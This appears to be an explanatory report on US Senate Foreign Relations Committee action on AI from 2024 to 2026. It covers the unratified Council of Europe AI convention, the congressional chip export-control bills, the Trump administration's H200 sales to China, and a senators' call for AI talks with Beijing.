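At the hearing, Cardin had listed treaties among the tools for setting international rules on AI. The United States signed one less than a year later, on September 5, 2024, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the US signature that day but no US ratification as of June 2026. The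 convention binds only the parties that ratify it, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

The convention covers AI systems from design to use. Parties must assess the risks to human rights and democracy, and give people enough information to challenge decisions made with AI. The Council of Europe says governments can apply these obligations directly to private companies or use "other measures" to meet the convention's aims. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* reports that the United States and its non-European allies had pushed for that choice. The convention also excludes national defense and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. These terms should have made it easier to persuade skeptical senators to support the convention.

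Biden never sent the convention to the Senate for a vote. As of August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page does not list it. The page lists an agreement on marine life in international waters, with action in December 2024, and a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates, with action on January 14, 2025. Biden was therefore still sending treaties to the Senate in his last weeks in office, which makes lack of time alone a less convincing explanation.

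The likely vote count is a better explanation. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described Senate acceptance of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. Still, Biden could have submitted the convention for a later Senate to consider, although the committee must restart its proceedings on a pending treaty in each new Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Cardin could have held a hearing on the convention or urged Biden to submit it.

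Other governments have also been slow to ratify the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024). According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the European Union ratified it on May 15, 2026, and was still the only party that June.

Even quick ratification of the convention would not have settled the argument from the 2023 hearing, because neither China nor Russia has signed it and its exemptions cover many of the military uses that worried Risch and Menendez. Ratification could have committed the United States and its allies to common rules, but Cardin would still have had no way to enforce them against China.

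## What changed under Risch and Shaheen?

Under Risch and Shaheen, the committee's AI work shifted from international norms to hardware. Members wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines away from China while helping friendly countries buy American technology. The two parties mostly agreed on this. The sharpest dispute was between the committee's Democrats and President Trump, who approved sales of more powerful chips to China six days after senators of both parties had argued against them.

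### The December 2025 hearing

The East Asia subcommittee held its AI hearing on December 2, 2025. Unlike at Cardin's 2023 hearing, all the witnesses came from outside government, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). The four witnesses, none of whom represented a chipmaker, were Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at the AI developer Anthropic; Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University; and James Mulvenon of the consulting firm Pamir.

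Ricketts, the subcommittee's chair, told the hearing that American leadership in AI "benefits the free world" and that China would use leadership in AI to spread "authoritarian values", according to MeriTalk. He considered it essential to deny Beijing advanced AI chips, the best of which American companies make.

Coons, the ranking member and likely next chair of the full committee, agreed. In opening remarks his office published in *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, he said he wanted American companies to build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of AI in the United States, which would take investment in chips, energy and talent. He also wanted to export the "full AI stack" (chips, cloud services and models) to allies and stop adversaries from building their own. He acknowledged that AI brings risks, but none of his principles dealt with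 safety rules or talks with China.

As his main evidence, Coons said that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, while American and allied companies made more than 10 million. He credited the first figure to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony that spring but introduced the second only with "we know". MeriTalk attributed both to Lutnick.

Chhabra made a similar claim in his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), citing Lutnick's appearance before a Senate Appropriations subcommittee on June 4, 2025. He put the gap in quantity at a factor of roughly 100, while Coons's numbers give a factor of 50. He added that the best American designs were about four times as capable as China's best. Even with Coons's ratio, that would mean a gap in total computing power of very roughly 200 to one. These figures cover only production,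 so they leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies bought, rented or smuggled.

Chhabra called access to chips and the tools to make them the most important factor that the United States could control. He conceded that China was ahead on energy and produced far more science and engineering graduates. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added. He argued that computing power was the one major resource in which China lagged. He praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, from China, and urged it to hold back the older H200 as well. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these restrictions because it competes with Chinese AI developers and doesn't sell chips.

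In his written testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Miller divided the AI contest into computing power, brain power and electrical power. At the hearing, he said China was unlikely to catch up in chips, but that its engineers could already build models almost as good as American ones. Mulvenon (2025), under the same title, covered the Chinese military's use of AI and its implications for chip controls.

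### Would controls push China to make its own chips?

In his testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Allen answered at length the common objection that export controls backfire by giving China a reason to build its own industry.

He accepted part of the objection. After the United States restricted sales to the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders called for self-reliance. The memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology. They started before any significant US controls applied to YMTC, because they feared future ones.

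Allen replied that wanting to replace foreign technology is different from being able to. China came to dominate solar cells and built a strong electric car industry, though the United States put no export controls on either. He also cited a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, which he read as showing that China had advanced fastest in the simpler parts of the chip industry, whether or not controls applied to them.

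The solar and car examples show that China can advance without being provoked, but not how quickly it would have advanced in chips without controls. Allen warned against being too certain about that. His example of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is more persuasive. In 2018, SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls blocked the sale. More than seven years later, Allen wrote, SMIC was still stuck at the 7-nanometer generation of chips, which Apple and Huawei had put into phones in 2018.

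Allen told the senators that China could design decent chips but could not make them without foreign machines. He therefore considered the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important. Miller also saw "real gaps" in those controls.

### Two bills on chips and equipment

Coons and Ricketts used the hearing to announce the SAFE Chips Act, which would write the existing limits on AI chip sales to China into law for 30 months. The Commerce Department can currently loosen those limits whenever the president wants, but under the bill he would need Congress to act first.

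On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The SAFE Chips Act would have prevented this loosening of the rules if Congress had already passed it.

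The MATCH Act deals with the machines. Ricketts introduced it with Risch and two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. Roll Call describes how it would work:

1. The Commerce and State departments would ask allied countries that supply chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to chip manufacturers in adversary nations.
2. If an ally did not adopt the controls, the United States would apply its own controls and license requirements to that country's companies.

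*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to act. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would be the most affected companies. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

Ricketts promoted the MATCH Act in the full committee too, raising it at a June 2026 hearing on the State Department's budget where Secretary of State Marco Rubio testified (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026)). He wanted the act to cover "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries could not build themselves.

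Both bills concern export controls, which belong to the Banking Committee. The MATCH Act has advanced through the annual defense bill. Senate leaders agreed in the summer of 2026 to add it along with two related measures:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, from Jim Banks of Indiana, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely, in data centers abroad.
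- **The Chip Security Act**, from Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require a way to track where exported chips end up.

Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chair, first backed the package on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to add the bills to the defense bill, which leaders expected to release within days. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

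The SAFE Chips Act is not among the three. The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose some of the same restrictions for a shorter time, but H200 sales would remain possible unless Congress blocked them.

### Objections from industry and allies

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, lobbied against the chip bills in September 2026. It argued that requiring trackers in American chips would make foreign buyers trust them less, and that the MATCH Act would harm diplomacy. Roll Call reports that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

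ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. Allen had answered the commercial objection at the 2025 hearing, arguing that demand for chipmaking machines depends on demand for chips. If China can't buy the advanced machines, he said, manufacturers elsewhere will buy them and make the chips instead.

The diplomatic objection remains. By Chhabra's account, the first Trump administration lobbied the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines, and the Biden administration coordinated broader restrictions with allies. The MATCH Act would add a deadline and a threat, which could bring faster results but could also make allies less willing to help enforce the controls. The State Department would have to lead much of the negotiation, under Foreign Relations' oversight.

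### What Risch did with the committee's own powers

The US Tech PATH Act, from Ricketts and Shaheen, would help foreign partners buy American technology. The committee approved it on June 17, 2026, along with 23 other bills. In a joint statement in the committee's *Read Out*, Risch and Shaheen said the act would make American technology more competitive.

The bill fits the argument Coons and Chhabra had made for exporting American AI. Chhabra told the subcommittee that the country whose AI infrastructure spread most widely would have enormous influence over how AI developed. He warned against repeating the 5G contest, in which he said foreign suppliers had filled gaps in China's technology until subsidized Chinese companies could crowd them out. Helping partners buy technology is also ordinary work for the Foreign Relations Committee, so Risch could bring the bill to a vote without waiting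 for Scott.

Since January 2025, Risch has sought joint work with allies and protection for technologies that China might acquire, much as he did in the 2021 China bill and at the 2023 hearing. The MATCH Act provides for both. In the June statement, he and Shaheen also praised the UNLOCK AUKUS Act, which concerns the pact with Britain and Australia. The Congressional Record shows that the committee reported two bills on undersea cables in February 2026, one of them about Taiwan's cables. But Ricketts was a lead sponsor of the SAFE Chips, MATCH and Tech PATH acts, and he did more than Risch to argue for them publicly.

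### The Democratic staff's case against Trump

Shaheen's staff set out their own priorities in two minority reports on competition with China. The July 2025 report focused on cuts to research funding and damage to America's reputation among foreign scientists. In March 2026, the Democratic staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) published a follow-up whose chapter on American competitiveness opened with chip sales.

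The staff called the H200 decision "a significant and misguided shift". They cited an estimate that the newly approved chips were up to 13 times more powerful than those China could get before. They also cited a House committee letter alleging that Nvidia had given "extensive technical support" to Chinese AI companies whose models the Chinese military used. Nvidia has said the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, but the military could still use AI that private companies developed on them.

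They added that China had already built competitive models with older chips. Better chips might help such capable developers even more, but their success also suggests that controls can't hold China back as much as the staff hoped.

The report also criticized agreements to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The staff pointed to the Emirati company G42's long relationship with China's Huawei, and said the White House had not explained how it would keep the technology secure. G42 says it has given up Chinese technology. Documents the staff reviewed indicated that the Emirates could receive hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year, which the staff thought might slow data center construction in the United States. That would be less than a tenth of what American and allied companies make, if Coons was right that they produce more than 10 million a year.

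The staff also suspected a conflict of interest. An investment firm tied to the Emirati leadership had put nearly $500 million into World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, shortly before the talks began. It is fair to ask whether the investment influenced the deal, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

This criticism is in some tension with the Tech PATH Act, which Shaheen sponsored two months later. Democrats and the administration both want partner countries to use American technology, but they disagree about which partners are safe and what the United States should demand before selling to them.

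### The administration's answer

Trump argued that selling H200s would support American jobs and manufacturing, and noted that the deal excluded Blackwell chips. In September 2026, White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Roll Call that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", days after the government moved to stop Chinese companies from using the latest chips remotely (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

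Licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released the day before make this harder to accept. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has linked both companies to the Chinese military. The total approved is more than four times the 200,000 chips that Lutnick had said China could make in a year.

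The administration can fairly reply that it approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Approvals also don't always lead to sales. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter, and by November it had stopped shipping them.

### A smaller role for the cyber bureau

Rubio's 2025 reorganization of the State Department also moved the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the department's top economic official. A separate Bureau of Emerging Threats took on security questions about cyberspace and AI, so the department no longer handled digital security and digital commerce in the same bureau.

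Fick had left as ambassador in January 2025, more than a year before the committee reported Adam Cassady's nomination to replace him. On the same day, according to the Congressional Record, the committee also reported Todd Steggerda's nomination to represent the United States at UN organizations in Geneva. Those organizations include the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for global communications.

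In their March 2026 report, the committee's Democratic staff had complained about gaps in this kind of American diplomacy. They wrote that more than half of US embassies had no Senate-confirmed ambassador and that the administration had withdrawn from more than 60 international organizations. Meanwhile, China had won the right to host the 2027 conference that will revise international rules for radio communications.

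### A call for talks with China

On September 23, 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, 17 senators, including Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on advanced AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* calls for common standards on how developers build, test and monitor AI models, and for human control over autonomous systems.

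Schumer, Kim and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference the same day to demand votes on the chip bills. The two efforts are compatible in principle, since the United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to technology. But China objects strongly to the chip bills and might demand looser controls in return for an agreement on safety.

The senators also wanted the two countries to use technology to verify that each was keeping its promises. Risch had asked in 2023 how anyone could police a laboratory behind a locked door. Verification is the right kind of answer to that question, but the senators did not explain how it would work.
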